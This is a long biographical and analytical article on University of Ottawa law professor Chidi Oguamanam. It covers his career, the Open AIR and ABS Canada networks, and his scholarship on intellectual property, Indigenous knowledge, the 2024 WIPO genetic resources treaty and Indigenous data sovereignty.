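# Chidi Oguamanam: career and scholarship of a University of Ottawa law professor

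## Education, legal practice and university posts

Chidi Oguamanam is a Nigerian-trained lawyer and a full professor of law at the University of Ottawa. He studies how intellectual property law treats the knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities, particularly about plants, medicines and farming. He founded ABS Canada, a research network that works with Indigenous organisations, and co-founded Open AIR, which studies innovation in Africa. In 2026 he joined a UNESCO commission on the ethics of science and technology.

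Intellectual property consists of legal rights over creations of the mind. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or selling an invention for a fixed number of years, and copyright gives an author similar control over copies of a work. Indigenous knowledge, which treaties usually call "traditional knowledge", is the knowledge that Indigenous peoples and local communities develop and hold. It includes know-how and practices that a community passes down through generations, often as part of its cultural and spiritual identity, according to the University of Ottawa's *Professor Chidi Oguamanam awarded University Research Chair in Sustainable Bio-Innovation*. Such knowledge is a poor fit for patent law, which requires an invention to be new and to have an identifiable inventor. A plant remedy that a whole community has used for generations will usually meet neither requirement, while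 a company that isolates the active compound from the same plant may meet both.

Genetic resources are plant, animal or microbial materials, such as seeds, medicinal herbs or soil bacteria, that contain genes and have actual or potential value. Companies and researchers collect them to make drugs, cosmetics and foods, and often rely on local people's knowledge to decide which plants to collect. In *The ABS Canada Initiative*, Oguamanam uses the common term "biopiracy" for outsiders seeking patents on the results without adequately paying or partnering with the people who supplied the material and the knowledge.

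Governments have been writing access and benefit sharing into treaties since the 1990s. Under this rule, users of genetic resources, or of the associated knowledge, need the providers' consent and must share the gains with them. The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity, sets out the details. Oguamanam presents the rule as a compromise that lets researchers keep using the material and gives the people who have looked after it a return, which should also encourage them to continue.

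Knowledge governance, the broadest of these terms, means the laws, institutions and practices that determine who controls, uses and profits from knowledge. It includes patent law, a seed bank's conditions of access, a university's ethics rules for fieldwork, and a community's customs about who may learn a remedy.

### Training and practice

Oguamanam earned his first law degree, the LL.B., from the University of Ife in south-western Nigeria in 1989. In 1990 he earned the B.L. from the Nigerian Law School, where law graduates must train before they can join the bar. He earned a master's degree in law, the LL.M., in 1993.

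These years come only from African Scientists, a directory of researchers. The University of Ottawa's current faculty profile, *Chidi Oguamanam*, lists all his degrees without years. The directory also credits the 1993 master's degree to the Nigerian Law School, which is probably a mistake. The Law School prepares graduates for the bar, and the Ottawa profile gives "Lagos" for both the B.L. and the LL.M., which would make the two easy to confuse.

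He practised intellectual property and corporate law before leaving for graduate study at the University of British Columbia. His profiles do not date this work, though seven years separate his master's degree in Lagos from his second LL.M., which he earned at British Columbia in 2000. He completed a Ph.D. there in 2003, and his theses preceded his first book, *International Law and Indigenous Knowledge* (2006). He belongs to the Nigerian Bar Association and the Nova Scotia Barristers' Society, and ABS Canada's *Previous Research Projects* lists an affiliation with Blackfriars LLP, a law firm in Lagos.

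He began his academic career in 2003 with a fellowship in health law and research ethics at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, through a programme of the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the federal funder of medical research. That date gives some support to the directory's date for his doctorate. He joined Dalhousie's law faculty, now the Schulich School of Law, in 2004 and ran its Law and Technology Institute from 2007 to 2011, first as acting director and then as director.

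At Dalhousie he mostly taught commercial and technology law: contracts, sale of goods, advanced intellectual property, and a placement course on bringing inventions to market. In 2008 he became an adjunct professor at the law school of Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio. There, according to CISDL's *Prof. Chidi Oguamanam*, he taught "Indigenous Peoples, Indigenous Knowledge and International Law", a course closer to his own research. He is a senior fellow at CISDL, the Centre for International Sustainable Development Law, a research centre at McGill University in Montreal.

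### The Ottawa posts

Oguamanam moved to Ottawa as an associate professor in July 2011, the date given in *Chidi Oguamanam*, his profile at a University of Ottawa research centre. By August 2022 he was a full professor, the highest regular rank.

Oguamanam belongs to the Common Law Section of the University of Ottawa's law faculty. The section teaches the judge-made system of private law that every province except Quebec inherited from England, while a separate Civil Law Section teaches Quebec's system, which descends from the French codes. He lectures to first-year students on contracts, using his own two-volume casebook, and also teaches intellectual property and human rights, agricultural knowledge systems, and biodiversity and food security. The doctoral projects he supervises include one on critical theories of Indigenous knowledge and another, supervised with his colleague Jeremy de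 Beer, on how patent law affects access to solar power in Nigeria.

He also belongs to three of the university's research centres: the Centre for Law, Technology and Society, one on health law and ethics, and one on environmental law and sustainability. A dispute over a patented medicinal plant could fall under any of them. The technology centre matters most to his daily work because it houses Open AIR.

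He also holds a University Research Chair in sustainable bio-innovation, Indigenous knowledge systems and global knowledge governance, which the university announced on 17 August 2022 (*Chidi Oguamanam Awarded University Research Chair in Sustainable Bio-Innovation*, 2022). The University of Ottawa awards these chairs to its own leading researchers for their research and their training of students, and they are separate from the federal government's Canada Research Chairs. Under the chair's research programme, he studies how knowledge governance can treat Indigenous peoples and local communities fairly, both as producers of knowledge and as claimants to its proceeds, in agriculture, health, climate, conservation and the arts. The programme treats new technology as both a threat and an opportunity, because it creates new ways to take a community's knowledge but may also give the holders of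 that knowledge a stronger bargaining position.

### Open AIR

Open AIR (Open African Innovation Research) is the larger of the two networks. Oguamanam and de Beer co-founded it and co-direct it. The University of Ottawa dates the network's work from 2006, when Oguamanam was still at Dalhousie. That date presumably includes earlier projects, since Open AIR describes itself as the successor to several. In *2023 Partnership Award winners*, a profile by Canada's federal research funder, the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, de Beer traces his own moment of insight to a 2008 journey with another collaborator, Dick Kawooya, to see how copyright worked in practice from Egypt to Senegal and Mozambique.

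Six institutions form Open AIR's core partnership: the universities of Ottawa, Cape Town and Johannesburg, Strathmore University in Kenya, the American University in Cairo, and the Nigerian Institute of Advanced Legal Studies. Researchers in more than 20 African countries now take part. Funding has come mainly from SSHRC and the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian state corporation that, according to Open AIR, Parliament set up in 1970 to support research in developing countries. The Queen Elizabeth Scholars programme has also contributed, and earlier funders include the German development ministry and the Open Society Foundations. According to Open AIR's *Annual Reports*, SSHRC has since awarded the network's researchers a second partnership grant, of C$2.5 million, for work on intellectual property and climate action.

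Open AIR's central problem is how to balance control over knowledge against access to it. The standard case for strong intellectual property rights is that people invest in new ideas when they can keep others from copying them. The network's researchers study settings where people innovate with few or no such rights, and ask whether sharing can help a business grow and who gains when it does. The University of Ottawa's *Open AIR* lists five clusters of research: technology hubs, informal innovation, Indigenous entrepreneurship, ways of measuring innovation, and laws and policies. Oguamanam has led the theme on Indigenous knowledge.

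From the start, the founders argued that Canada would learn more from Africa than it could teach there. Oguamanam illustrated the point for SSHRC with a broken iPhone. In Canada the owner takes it to a shop, but in Africa, he said, the owner takes it to a 12-year-old, who will reassemble and fix it. This is only an anecdote, but behind it is a more substantial research claim that patents do not capture what goes on in informal economies, so a government that counts patents will undercount its country's innovation.

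SSHRC also credits the network with influencing policy. Members worked with the African Union and the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa on an internal advisory report about trade in knowledge under the African Continental Free Trade Area. According to SSHRC, government negotiators relied on the report, and it supplied the conceptual basis for an international protocol. SSHRC funded the project and so has reasons to praise it, but the claim is specific and describes a more direct influence on law than most academic networks can show.

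### ABS Canada

ABS Canada, short for access and benefit sharing, grew out of a paper that Oguamanam published in 2011, the year after governments concluded the Nagoya Protocol. He argued that Canada both uses genetic resources, through its biotechnology industry, and supplies them, often from places where Indigenous peoples hold knowledge about them, and that it should therefore take the lead on access and benefit sharing. Instead, the government indicated in 2012 that it would not ratify the Protocol because it was unprepared to carry it out at home. According to ABS Canada, another official reason was the lack of a national policy.

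A SSHRC grant in 2014 funded a project to start a national conversation, and the network of professors, students and Indigenous organisations formed around it. The network worked mainly through regional focus groups, which it ran jointly with Indigenous organisations and leaders. The groups met in Moncton in 2015, Ottawa in 2016 and Saskatoon in 2017, and outside experts gave training at the meetings. The Indigenous participants kept the right to issue their own account and resolutions, and in October 2015 the Maritime Aboriginal Peoples Council issued a statement on how others may obtain and use genetic resources and the knowledge that goes with them. Indigenous organisations had already raised the subject before the network existed, in a declaration from Truro, Nova Scotia, in March 2011. Oguamanam calls it perhaps the first major response to the subject in Canada to come exclusively from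 Indigenous people.

Participants at the meetings accused Canada of negotiating the Protocol without consulting them and of favouring industry. They asked for a national consultation table at which 73 Indigenous nations would deal with the government nation to nation. They also criticised the idea of access and benefit sharing itself, arguing that it treats knowledge and nature as property for a market and separates genetic resources from a world that Indigenous traditions regard as a connected whole. That objection is awkward for the network, which exists to promote a fair version of the rule, and Oguamanam deserves credit for reporting it. But he was writing as the organiser, so the council's own statement is better evidence of what one Indigenous body wanted.

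The network also tries to build expertise. Open AIR paid for members of African Indigenous and local communities to attend a symposium in Saskatoon in May 2017 and describe their experience to Canadian counterparts. In a later chapter on the work with the Maritime council, Oguamanam and Roger Hunka argue for more exchanges like this. They point out that Canada is used to funding such training in poorer countries, and that its own Aboriginal peoples could learn from communities in the global South that have already dealt with access and benefit sharing. The symposium papers appeared in a 2019 book that Oguamanam edited. ABS Canada's *Access and Benefit Sharing in Canada* criticizes the country's continued lack of a comprehensive federal system, despite years of advocacy.

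### Honours and fellowships

The Royal Society of Canada named Oguamanam to its College of New Scholars, Artists and Scientists in 2016. The College recognises high achievement early in a career and may elect up to 100 members a year for seven-year terms, according to the University of Ottawa. Membership is separate from fellowship of the Royal Society itself. In 2024, the African Academy of Sciences elected him a Fellow in its section for the cultural sciences, humanities and social sciences. Its fellowship recognises established scholars for their contribution to research and policy in Africa. The Academy elected 72 Fellows and 16 Associate Fellows across all disciplines in its combined classes of 2023 and 2024.

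Oguamanam's other listed posts are affiliations, which reflect whom he works with more than his standing. He has been a senior research fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a policy institute in Waterloo, Ontario. The University of Ottawa listed that post in 2022, and Open AIR's *Chidi Oguamanam* still lists it, but his current faculty profile does not, so it may have ended. He holds a research fellowship at the University of Cape Town's Intellectual Property Unit, and his own website, *Professor Chidi Oguamanam*, also lists an adjunct professorship at the University of Venda in South Africa.

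Oguamanam is a Distinguished Visiting Research Professor at the University of Johannesburg. The University of Ottawa's description of the post mentions a South African Research Chair in innovation and sustainable development. This more likely refers to the group he visits than to a chair he holds himself, because Erika Kraemer-Mbula, one of Open AIR's leaders, holds such a chair at Johannesburg.

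Oguamanam and de Beer received SSHRC's 2023 Partnership Award, worth C$50,000 in research funding, as co-leads of Open AIR. The award is one of five Impact Awards, which SSHRC calls its highest honours; the Gold Medal is the top award. Universities nominate candidates, and a jury from several disciplines chooses among them. The Partnership Award honours a formal partnership rather than an individual's scholarship, and SSHRC's *Leading social sciences and humanities researchers recognized for excellence and impact* (2023) names four African partners alongside the co-leads: Kraemer-Mbula, Caroline Ncube and Tobias Schonwetter in South Africa, and Nagla Rizk in Egypt.

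### The UNESCO commission

Oguamanam has advised governments and Indigenous communities for years, and he took part in the World Intellectual Property Organization's negotiations for a 2024 treaty on genetic resources. In 2026, he began a four-year appointment to UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST). The University of Ottawa's *Professor Chidi Oguamanam appointed to UNESCO World Commission* connects the appointment to his work on who benefits from innovation, at a time when biotechnology and AI are changing how people produce and sell knowledge.

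Under UNESCO's *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), the Director-General appoints the commission's 18 members after consulting national commissions and academies of science. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Oguamanam represents neither Canada nor Nigeria. The commission's task is to advise UNESCO and other decision-makers, to spot early signs of risk, and to encourage discussion between scientists, governments and the public. Sydnes (2021), in *COMEST*, describes it as a forum of reflection with a mandate to formulate ethical principles.

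Under its statutes, the commission cannot make binding rules or investigate or penalise anyone. It also lacks full control of its programme. The Director-General calls an ordinary session once every two years, draws up the agenda after consulting the commission's president, and passes the resulting report and recommendations to UNESCO's governing bodies.

A COMEST text can still have wide influence if governments adopt its ideas. One of its working groups wrote the *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of member states. UNESCO then used the study as the basis for its Recommendation on AI ethics. According to IAMCR's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, a separate group of experts helped prepare the draft in 2020, and governments negotiated over it in 2021. UNESCO's General Conference adopted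 the Recommendation that November, but member states have no legal duty to follow it.

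## His books on intellectual property and Indigenous knowledge

Oguamanam has argued since he was a graduate student that intellectual property law rewards knowledge presented in the form used by Western science and leaves other knowledge free for anyone to take. His proposed solution has changed considerably.

### The two theses

Oguamanam's master's thesis, *Biological diversity and intellectual property rights*, starts from the agreement between rich and poor countries that people who look after wild habitats need an incentive to continue, and that intellectual property could provide it. The countries disagreed about how it could do so. Outsiders had long treated local knowledge of plants as part of a "global intellectual commons" that anyone could exploit. Oguamanam thought the Convention on Biological Diversity had arguably ended that idea but had not resolved the dispute over property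 rights.

Oguamanam thought rich countries were reluctant to treat Indigenous knowledge as intellectual property partly because the knowledge is informal, but mostly because of a political and ideological conflict over intellectual property itself. The usual compromise was a *sui generis* system, a purpose-built set of rights separate from patents and copyright. Oguamanam found this unpersuasive, arguing that Indigenous knowledge qualifies as intellectual property on its merits and that the law should recognise it as such. He expected little help from international law because TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on minimum standards of intellectual property, had further weakened the position of Indigenous knowledge. National law seemed to him the better option.

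In his doctoral thesis, *International law, plant biodiversity and the protection of indigenous knowledge*, he was much less sure that admission to the existing system would help. He now concentrated on traditional medicine and international attempts to protect it. He argued that patents exist to validate a Western scientific approach, and that forcing a healer's knowledge to fit that approach could damage the knowledge. *Sui generis* rights could do the same if their designers ignored other ways of knowing. He proposed a "cross-cultural approach" that would start from the customary rules communities already have for protecting knowledge.

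Oguamanam had first thought that rich countries were keeping Indigenous knowledge out of a category where it belonged, but by his doctoral thesis he thought the category itself was too narrow. The titles also suggest a move from national to international law, but this change was smaller, because in the thesis he still gives national governments the main job of promoting the new approach at community level.

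Two articles from the following years help explain Oguamanam's growing interest in international law. In one, *Between Reality and Rhetoric* (2003), he found plenty of support for traditional medicine in treaties and World Health Organization policy. He thought this support would remain rhetoric until somebody dealt with the conflict between biomedicine and traditional medicine over what counts as medical knowledge.

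In *Protecting indigenous knowledge in international law* (2004), Oguamanam criticised the state. The United Nations had applied its decolonisation policy only to overseas territories, under what lawyers call the salt-water doctrine. Colonies in Africa and Asia became independent, while the Indigenous peoples of Canada or Australia remained inside states that settlers had built. He argued that protecting their knowledge gave Indigenous peoples in different states a common cause, and that UN bodies offered a way round unhelpful governments. One of his examples is Sandra Lovelace, who lost her Indian status under Canadian law when she married a man without it. She complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found Canada in breach in 1981, and Canada later changed the law. The article helps explain why a Nigerian lawyer writes about African healers and Canadian First Nations as one subject,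 but its argument for going round governments fits poorly with a plan for national governments to lead.

The law school's repository dates both the master's thesis, *Biological diversity and intellectual property rights*, and the doctoral thesis to 2009, which is almost certainly when the university put the scans online. The university's main library catalogue dates the master's thesis to 2000 and its online release to July 2009.

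### Where patent law goes wrong

Turmeric is probably the best-known case of a patent on a traditional remedy. In March 1995 the US patent office granted two researchers at the University of Mississippi Medical Center a patent on using turmeric to heal wounds. People in India have put turmeric on cuts for centuries. India's state-run Council of Scientific and Industrial Research asked the office to re-examine the patent and sent printed evidence, including a Sanskrit text and a 1953 paper from an Indian medical journal. The office rejected the patent's claims in 1997.

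The Mississippi researchers could meet the requirement of an identifiable inventor by naming themselves, but nobody knows who first put turmeric on a wound. The novelty requirement was just as one-sided, because it keeps a community from patenting its own old remedy but does not stop an outsider from doing so if the patent examiner has never heard of the earlier use.

American law at the time made matters worse. Knowledge or use in a foreign country counted against a patent only if someone had patented it there or described it in print, so unwritten use in an Indian village did not count. Congress removed the geographical limit in a reform that took effect in 2013, though oral knowledge remains hard to prove. India won because it could submit texts from its long written medical tradition, which a community that passes on its remedies by word of mouth could not have done.

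A patent lasts about twenty years, which may be long enough for a company to recover its laboratory costs. But a community that sees itself as keeping a remedy for its descendants would have to publish the details in its patent application and would then lose control of them within a generation.

Lawmakers could in principle relax each of these rules, but Oguamanam's own objection would remain. He argued in his doctoral thesis that the drug in traditional medicine is part of a whole treatment, and that patients and healers do not separate the plant from the treatment's psychological and social elements. Biomedicine removes those elements, and a patent can cover only what is left. In a chapter title in his first book, he calls this the "filtration" of Indigenous knowledge.

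He adds a historical argument in *The WIPO Treaty on Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* (2025). Formal patent law began in Venice in 1474, and European states wrote the main international conventions in the 1880s, when most non-Western countries were colonies. In colonial thinking, colonised peoples lacked the intellect to invent anything. Oguamanam argues that lawmakers therefore excluded their knowledge well before anyone claimed it was conceptually incompatible with intellectual property. This is a good point about the order of events, but it does not show that the two are compatible.

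He also responds to the United States and its drug companies, which accused developing countries of free riding by copying their products. He replies that the companies were themselves using communities' knowledge of plants without paying. He cites an estimate that following local use of medicinal plants raises the chance of developing a successful drug by more than 70 per cent. The size of that benefit is hard to judge without knowing how often a search without this guidance succeeds, and he concedes that some claims about the contribution of Indigenous knowledge are exaggerated.

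### The books

*International Law and Indigenous Knowledge* (2006) takes up the argument of his doctorate. Indigenous knowledge, Oguamanam writes, creates a crisis of legitimacy for intellectual property. Roughly, people from other cultures have little reason to respect a system that claims to reward the creations of the human mind but recognises only one culture's way of creating. He concludes that lawyers need to rethink the concept of intellectual property instead of trying to fit Indigenous knowledge into the existing one. The chapters cover international law on plant-based medicine, then the social setting in which healers work, patents, and finally a "cross-cultural dialogue" on intellectual property. The book is more hopeful than this diagnosis suggests, because he thought that international law and policy had already begun to move in the right direction.

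*Intellectual Property in Global Governance: A Development Question*, which catalogues date to 2011 or 2012, turns to the broader question of whether the international system that grew up around TRIPS serves poorer countries. Oguamanam summarises the case against that system in his 2025 article. TRIPS set a minimum level of protection but no maximum, so the United States and Europe could press for stricter rules in separate deals with individual countries. It also restricted India's production of cheap generic medicines during the AIDS epidemic. The United States demanded strong protection from other countries, although it had not provided such protection itself when it was industrialising.

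One of the exceptions in TRIPS is compulsory licensing, which lets a government authorise copies of a patented drug without the owner's consent. Oguamanam regards it as more theory than practice. That seems too strong, since Thailand and Brazil both used compulsory licences for an AIDS drug in 2006 and 2007. However, few governments have followed them.

He also helped produce two Open AIR books published around 2014. *Innovation and Intellectual Property* collects case studies of how Africans share and protect new ideas, and *Knowledge and Innovation in Africa* sets out scenarios for the continent up to 2035.

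*Genetic Resources, Justice and Reconciliation*, the Cambridge volume that grew out of ABS Canada, applies the Nagoya Protocol's rule on access and benefit sharing to Canada, a rich country with Indigenous peoples of its own. The book presents the rule as part of reconciliation, the Canadian term for repairing relations with those peoples. Some sources date the volume 2018 and others 2019, probably because Cambridge put the chapters online in December 2018, ahead of the printed book's date. In *Biopiracy Flashpoints and Increasing Tensions over ABS in Canada* (2018), one of his own chapters, Oguamanam uses Canadian case studies to argue that biopiracy is a growing problem there and to test how well existing policy deals with it. Another of his chapters concerns big data.

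### Reviews and objections

Reviewers liked the 2006 book. Graham Reynolds, in the *Alberta Law Review Supplement*, highlighted its "bottom-up" approach, which he thought could protect knowledge while respecting the cultural identity of the people who hold it. Thom Alcoze, in the *Canadian Journal of Native Studies*, valued it as a guide through complicated negotiations between international law and Indigenous property rights. These comments come from extracts in 49th Shelf, a catalogue of Canadian books. Such extracts are meant to sell books, so they are a poor guide to what reviewers disputed.

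A more serious challenge comes from people who share his dislike of biopiracy but doubt that property rights are the solution. A property right needs an owner and a boundary. Peoples on both sides of a border may use the same plant in the same way, and an exclusive right for one of them could shut out the others. If the right never expired, as a custodian community might well want, a remedy that anyone can now study or make would permanently leave the public domain. India won the turmeric case by showing that the knowledge was already public. The decision earned Indian communities nothing, but it left everyone free to use turmeric without asking permission.

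Oguamanam replies that Indigenous knowledge entered the public domain because colonial powers treated it as raw material, not because its holders gave it away. The colonial powers treated it this way because they did not believe that its holders could create anything. This history is a strong reason to distrust the label "public domain", but it does not determine what should happen to a remedy that millions of people already use.

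He also argues that protection does not have to copy intellectual property. The customary rules he starts from may limit who can learn or practise a remedy without making it something to sell. This is his best answer to the worry about markets, but a patent examiner in another country has no obvious way to find a community's customs, let alone apply them.

By 2025 he was putting less weight on theory. He called the worries about incompatibility "credible and legitimate", but pointed out that scholars had spent most of their energy on them while the search for a *sui generis* right had largely failed. He preferred to make patent applicants disclose where their material and knowledge came from, a far more modest reform than rethinking intellectual property. Such a rule takes nothing out of the public domain, but it also gives communities no power to refuse and no right to payment.

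### The WIPO treaty

Member states of the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted that reform on 24 May 2024 in the Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge. The idea went back to 1999, when Colombia tried to insert a similar rule into a treaty on patent formalities. The next year, WIPO set up a committee on the matter, which began negotiating a text about a decade later.

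Oguamanam attended the talks for about ten years, with the Nigerian government's support, in a delegation that included Nigerian officials and Ruth Okediji of Harvard Law School. According to the University of Ottawa, he served on expert committees and gave technical advice to the African states, the Indigenous Caucus and a group of like-minded countries. The groups he advised show clearly enough which side he supported. The university calls his role "pivotal", but outsiders can hardly measure one adviser's influence on a text that so many governments negotiated.

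The treaty covers patent applications for inventions "based on" genetic resources or associated traditional knowledge. This means that the resource or knowledge was necessary for the invention, and that the invention depends on its specific properties. The applicant must then disclose:

| What the invention uses | What the applicant must name | If that is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic resources | The country of origin | The source of the resources |
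| Associated traditional knowledge | The Indigenous people or local community that provided it | The source of the knowledge |

An applicant who knows none of this must say so. Patent offices do not have to check whether the disclosure is true. The rule does not apply to applications filed before a country joined.

Governments must normally give applicants a chance to correct a failure to disclose. They may not revoke a patent solely because the applicant left the information out, unless there was fraudulent intent. Oguamanam thinks this threshold is high and the drafting convoluted, but he also has doubts about revocation, because once a patent is revoked, anyone can use the information in it, including information that came from a community. He regrets that the negotiators dropped an earlier provision for settling disputes.

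In his sharpest criticism of the text, he returns to a subject from his doctoral thesis. He argues that "specific properties" is a sensible phrase for a molecule, but that it is unclear what the specific properties of a body of unwritten knowledge would be. In his view, the negotiators missed a chance to bridge the two systems, if that was ever possible. But he calls the clause on Indigenous participation in the treaty's Assembly pathbreaking, although the representatives will attend only as observers.

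IPWatchdog's opinion article *The WIPO Treaty on Genetic Resources* (2025) accepts that protecting Indigenous knowledge is a worthy goal but argues that the patent system is the wrong tool. It objects that applicants would have to disclose origins even when these have no bearing on whether the invention deserves a patent. Origins will often be irrelevant to that question, but in the turmeric case the origin mattered a great deal, because an examiner who knew that the idea came from Indian household medicine would have known where to look for earlier uses.

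Oguamanam criticizes the United States most harshly. On the last day of a committee session in June 2018, most delegations were ready to send a revised draft forward. The American delegation refused, complaining that the draft omitted many of its proposals and that the small groups working on it had not been inclusive. Japan supported the objection, and without consensus the draft did not advance. Oguamanam calls this a "bushwhack" that backfired. The committee's Australian chair, Ian Goss, then wrote his own text, and in July 2022 the WIPO General Assembly made it the basis for the final treaty conference.

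He also accuses the United States and its allies of flooding the committee with partisan studies, and of believing that no outcome would be best. The committee's reports record the events of 2018, but the motive is his inference, and he was advising the other side. The Americans did have a substantive argument, that a new disclosure requirement would cause delay and uncertainty for patents. Japan wanted databases that examiners could search instead. Oguamanam accepts databases as a supplement, but warns that they are expensive and open to hacking. He returned to digitisation in a 2026 article.

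In ABS Canada's *The New WIPO Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge Treaty* (2024), Oguamanam described the treaty on the day of its adoption as a "symbolic and modest" step. Do Vale Alves (2024) also regards its contribution to fairness as symbolic, though highly valuable. The treaty needs 15 ratifications or accessions to enter into force, a threshold Oguamanam did not think was very high, but only four states had joined by August 2026. Malawi ratified in December 2024, Uganda in July 2025 and Peru in July 2026, and Albania acceded in March 2026, according to the Dutch government's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge*. WHO (2026) reported that in September Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, the Brazilian ambassador who had presided over the 2024 conference, was still stressing the need for ratifications.

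In ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly*, written in July 2026, Oguamanam called progress incremental and saw no strong interest yet among industrialised countries. He criticised the United States for leading the opposition to changes that would accommodate the new disclosures in the Patent Cooperation Treaty, the system for filing one international patent application covering many countries. The United States also led industrialised states in refusing to fund Indigenous participants in the committee from WIPO's regular budget, which leaves those participants dependent on donations. The title of a 2026 article of his, listed by the University of Ottawa, describes American diplomacy on intellectual property as "isolationist".

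However, he thinks the treaty needs such countries. They hold most of the patents that use genetic resources and associated knowledge, so a disclosure rule that their patent offices ignore will miss most of the patents it was written to cover. Some of the treaty's supporters are reluctant too. WIPO (2026) counted 44 signatories in March, including Australia and Switzerland, but signing does not bind a state to the treaty. Nigeria, whose government supported his decade at the talks, signed on the first day but had not ratified by August 2026.

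## How his work came to take in data and AI

A rule that makes patent applicants disclose where a plant came from does little good if the applicant has only a computer file that doesn't record the origin. Oguamanam came to this problem through the Nagoya Protocol. The governments that negotiated it mostly pictured a researcher asking for consent, agreeing on terms and taking a physical sample back to a laboratory. But a laboratory can now read the order of the chemical letters in a plant's DNA and post the sequence in a public database. Anyone can then study it without obtaining the plant or meeting the people who explained its uses.

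### From a plant to a file

Suppose healers in one valley put the leaves of a shrub on infected wounds. A botanist hears about this, gets the community's consent and signs an agreement to share any profits. Her laboratory sequences the shrub's DNA and deposits the results in a public database, as scientific journals usually require. The entry lists the species and the country, but not the healers or the agreement.

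Five years later, a company trains an AI model on sequences from thousands of plants to predict which genes make compounds that kill bacteria. The model identifies one of the shrub's genes and generates an altered version. The company orders the altered DNA from a supplier, puts it into yeast and sells the resulting compound in a wound cream.

The company has never handled the shrub or signed the botanist's agreement, and the botanist has no profits to share. Even an honest company might not know the healers exist. If it did, it would struggle to work out what it owed them, because the model was trained on data about thousands of plants. Yet the shrub might not be in the database if the healers had not led the botanist to it.

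Oguamanam wrote about "digital DNA" with Vipal Jain in 2017. In *ABS*, his chapter on big data in the 2018 Cambridge volume, he argued that communities still have a claim in cases of this kind. The Protocol's duties depend on "utilization", which it defines as research and development on the genetic or biochemical composition of genetic resources. In his view, studying a sequence on a computer is research on that composition, so the duties apply even if no physical material was shipped. The Protocol also defines "derivatives" as compounds that occur naturally in an organism, even if they contain no genes. He reads this as an opening for claims over synthetic biology, in which scientists build or redesign biological parts.

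The obvious objection is that the Convention defines genetic resources as genetic *material*, and a file is not material. Oguamanam concedes that the Protocol does not deal with sequence data directly, and that the Convention's own experts disagreed about whether it counts. His reading of "utilization" is plausible, but his argument is weaker for the altered gene, which does not occur in nature. He answers that it is dubious to say scientists build such things without any inspiration from nature. That may be true, but if inspiration were enough for a legal claim, nearly everything in biotechnology would be open to one.

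He also worried about non-genetic data. Researchers who work with Indigenous communities often set up project websites with maps, recordings and photographs. They may post conditions of use, but he thinks these are mostly unenforceable, and outsiders can mine the material without the community knowing.

The Convention's members have since agreed to share the benefits of sequence data through a common fund, without answering the legal question. They agreed to this in December 2022 and decided how the fund would work in November 2024, in Cali, Colombia. Larger companies in industries that rely on sequence data, including AI services, should pay the fund 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue, but the Convention does not oblige them to. At least half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

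The Cali Fund can work even when provenance is lost, since the maker of the wound cream could pay without knowing about the healers. But the healers would have no chance to refuse, and their share would not depend on what they contributed.

### Control over data

The 2018 chapter ends with data sovereignty, a state's right to govern the collection, ownership and use of data within its jurisdiction. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their communities, lands, resources and knowledge. With this idea, Oguamanam could ask for more than a share of the profits, and it led him to subjects far from plants.

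*Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Oguamanam, 2019), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, is largely about surveys and statistics. Indigenous peoples complain that outsiders have "researched them to death", yet their own governments often lack accurate figures for planning. Oguamanam takes two American examples from a study by Stephanie Carroll Rainie and colleagues.

The Ysleta del Sur Pueblo, near El Paso, lost much of its income when Texas closed its gaming business, but the 2000 census did not capture the decline. The tribe designed its own survey with the University of Texas at El Paso and added it to the yearly enrolment, when members update their details around their birthdays. About 90 per cent responded. The Cheyenne River Sioux in South Dakota, where unemployment was close to 90 per cent, surveyed families about work, debt, childcare and many other topics,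 and used the results to plan job training.

These are good examples of a government learning about its own people. They give weaker support to Oguamanam's statement that paying for such projects is "guaranteed" to equip Indigenous peoples to resist colonialism in their everyday acts. Universities helped both tribes, and he acknowledges that many communities need more expertise in research, data storage and privacy.

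He also connects data to the Canadian government's constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples before it approves projects that may affect their rights. The Supreme Court of Canada decided five relevant cases between 2014 and 2018. The duty concerns the process and does not guarantee a particular result, so much depends on the information a community can bring to the discussion. A First Nation with its own records of where people hunt and fish does not have to rely on a pipeline company's assessment.

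Oguamanam (2020), in *Indigenous Peoples, Data Sovereignty, and Self-Determination*, covers much of the same material but says more about open data and Africa. His historical account starts in 1994, when Canada's federal health department launched three long-term national health surveys that left out most members of First Nations, who with the Inuit and Métis make up Canada's Indigenous peoples. The next year, the department invited First Nations representatives to join a supplementary survey. They took charge of it, and a First Nations committee delivered the first Regional Health Survey in 1997. First Nations owned the results, and the government could use them only under a limited licence.

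The OCAP principles came out of that work. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, the committee's successor, administers them and has trademarked the name:

| Principle | What it means |
|---|---|
| Ownership | A community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information |
| Control | The community has a say at every stage of research, from the questions to the publication |
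| Access | The community can obtain data about itself, wherever it is, and decide who else may see it |
| Possession | The community, or a body it trusts, physically holds the data |

Possession may look like a technicality, but without it the other principles depend on the goodwill of whoever has the files.

OCAP is a First Nations standard, while the CARE principles, which came out of a 2018 workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, are for Indigenous peoples everywhere. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. It responds to the FAIR principles, popular among scientists, which are meant to make data easy to share by making it findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE deals with who makes decisions about data and who benefits from it. Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty want researchers to follow both sets of principles.

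The International Open Data Charter of 2015 defines open data as data that "anyone, anytime, anywhere" may freely use, reuse and pass on. A community cannot accept this definition for its data and also decide who sees it. Oguamanam praises much of the charter, but he agrees with Rainie and colleagues that it conflicts directly with Indigenous rights, probably because its drafters did not involve Indigenous peoples. He adds that some sacred knowledge should not become data at all.

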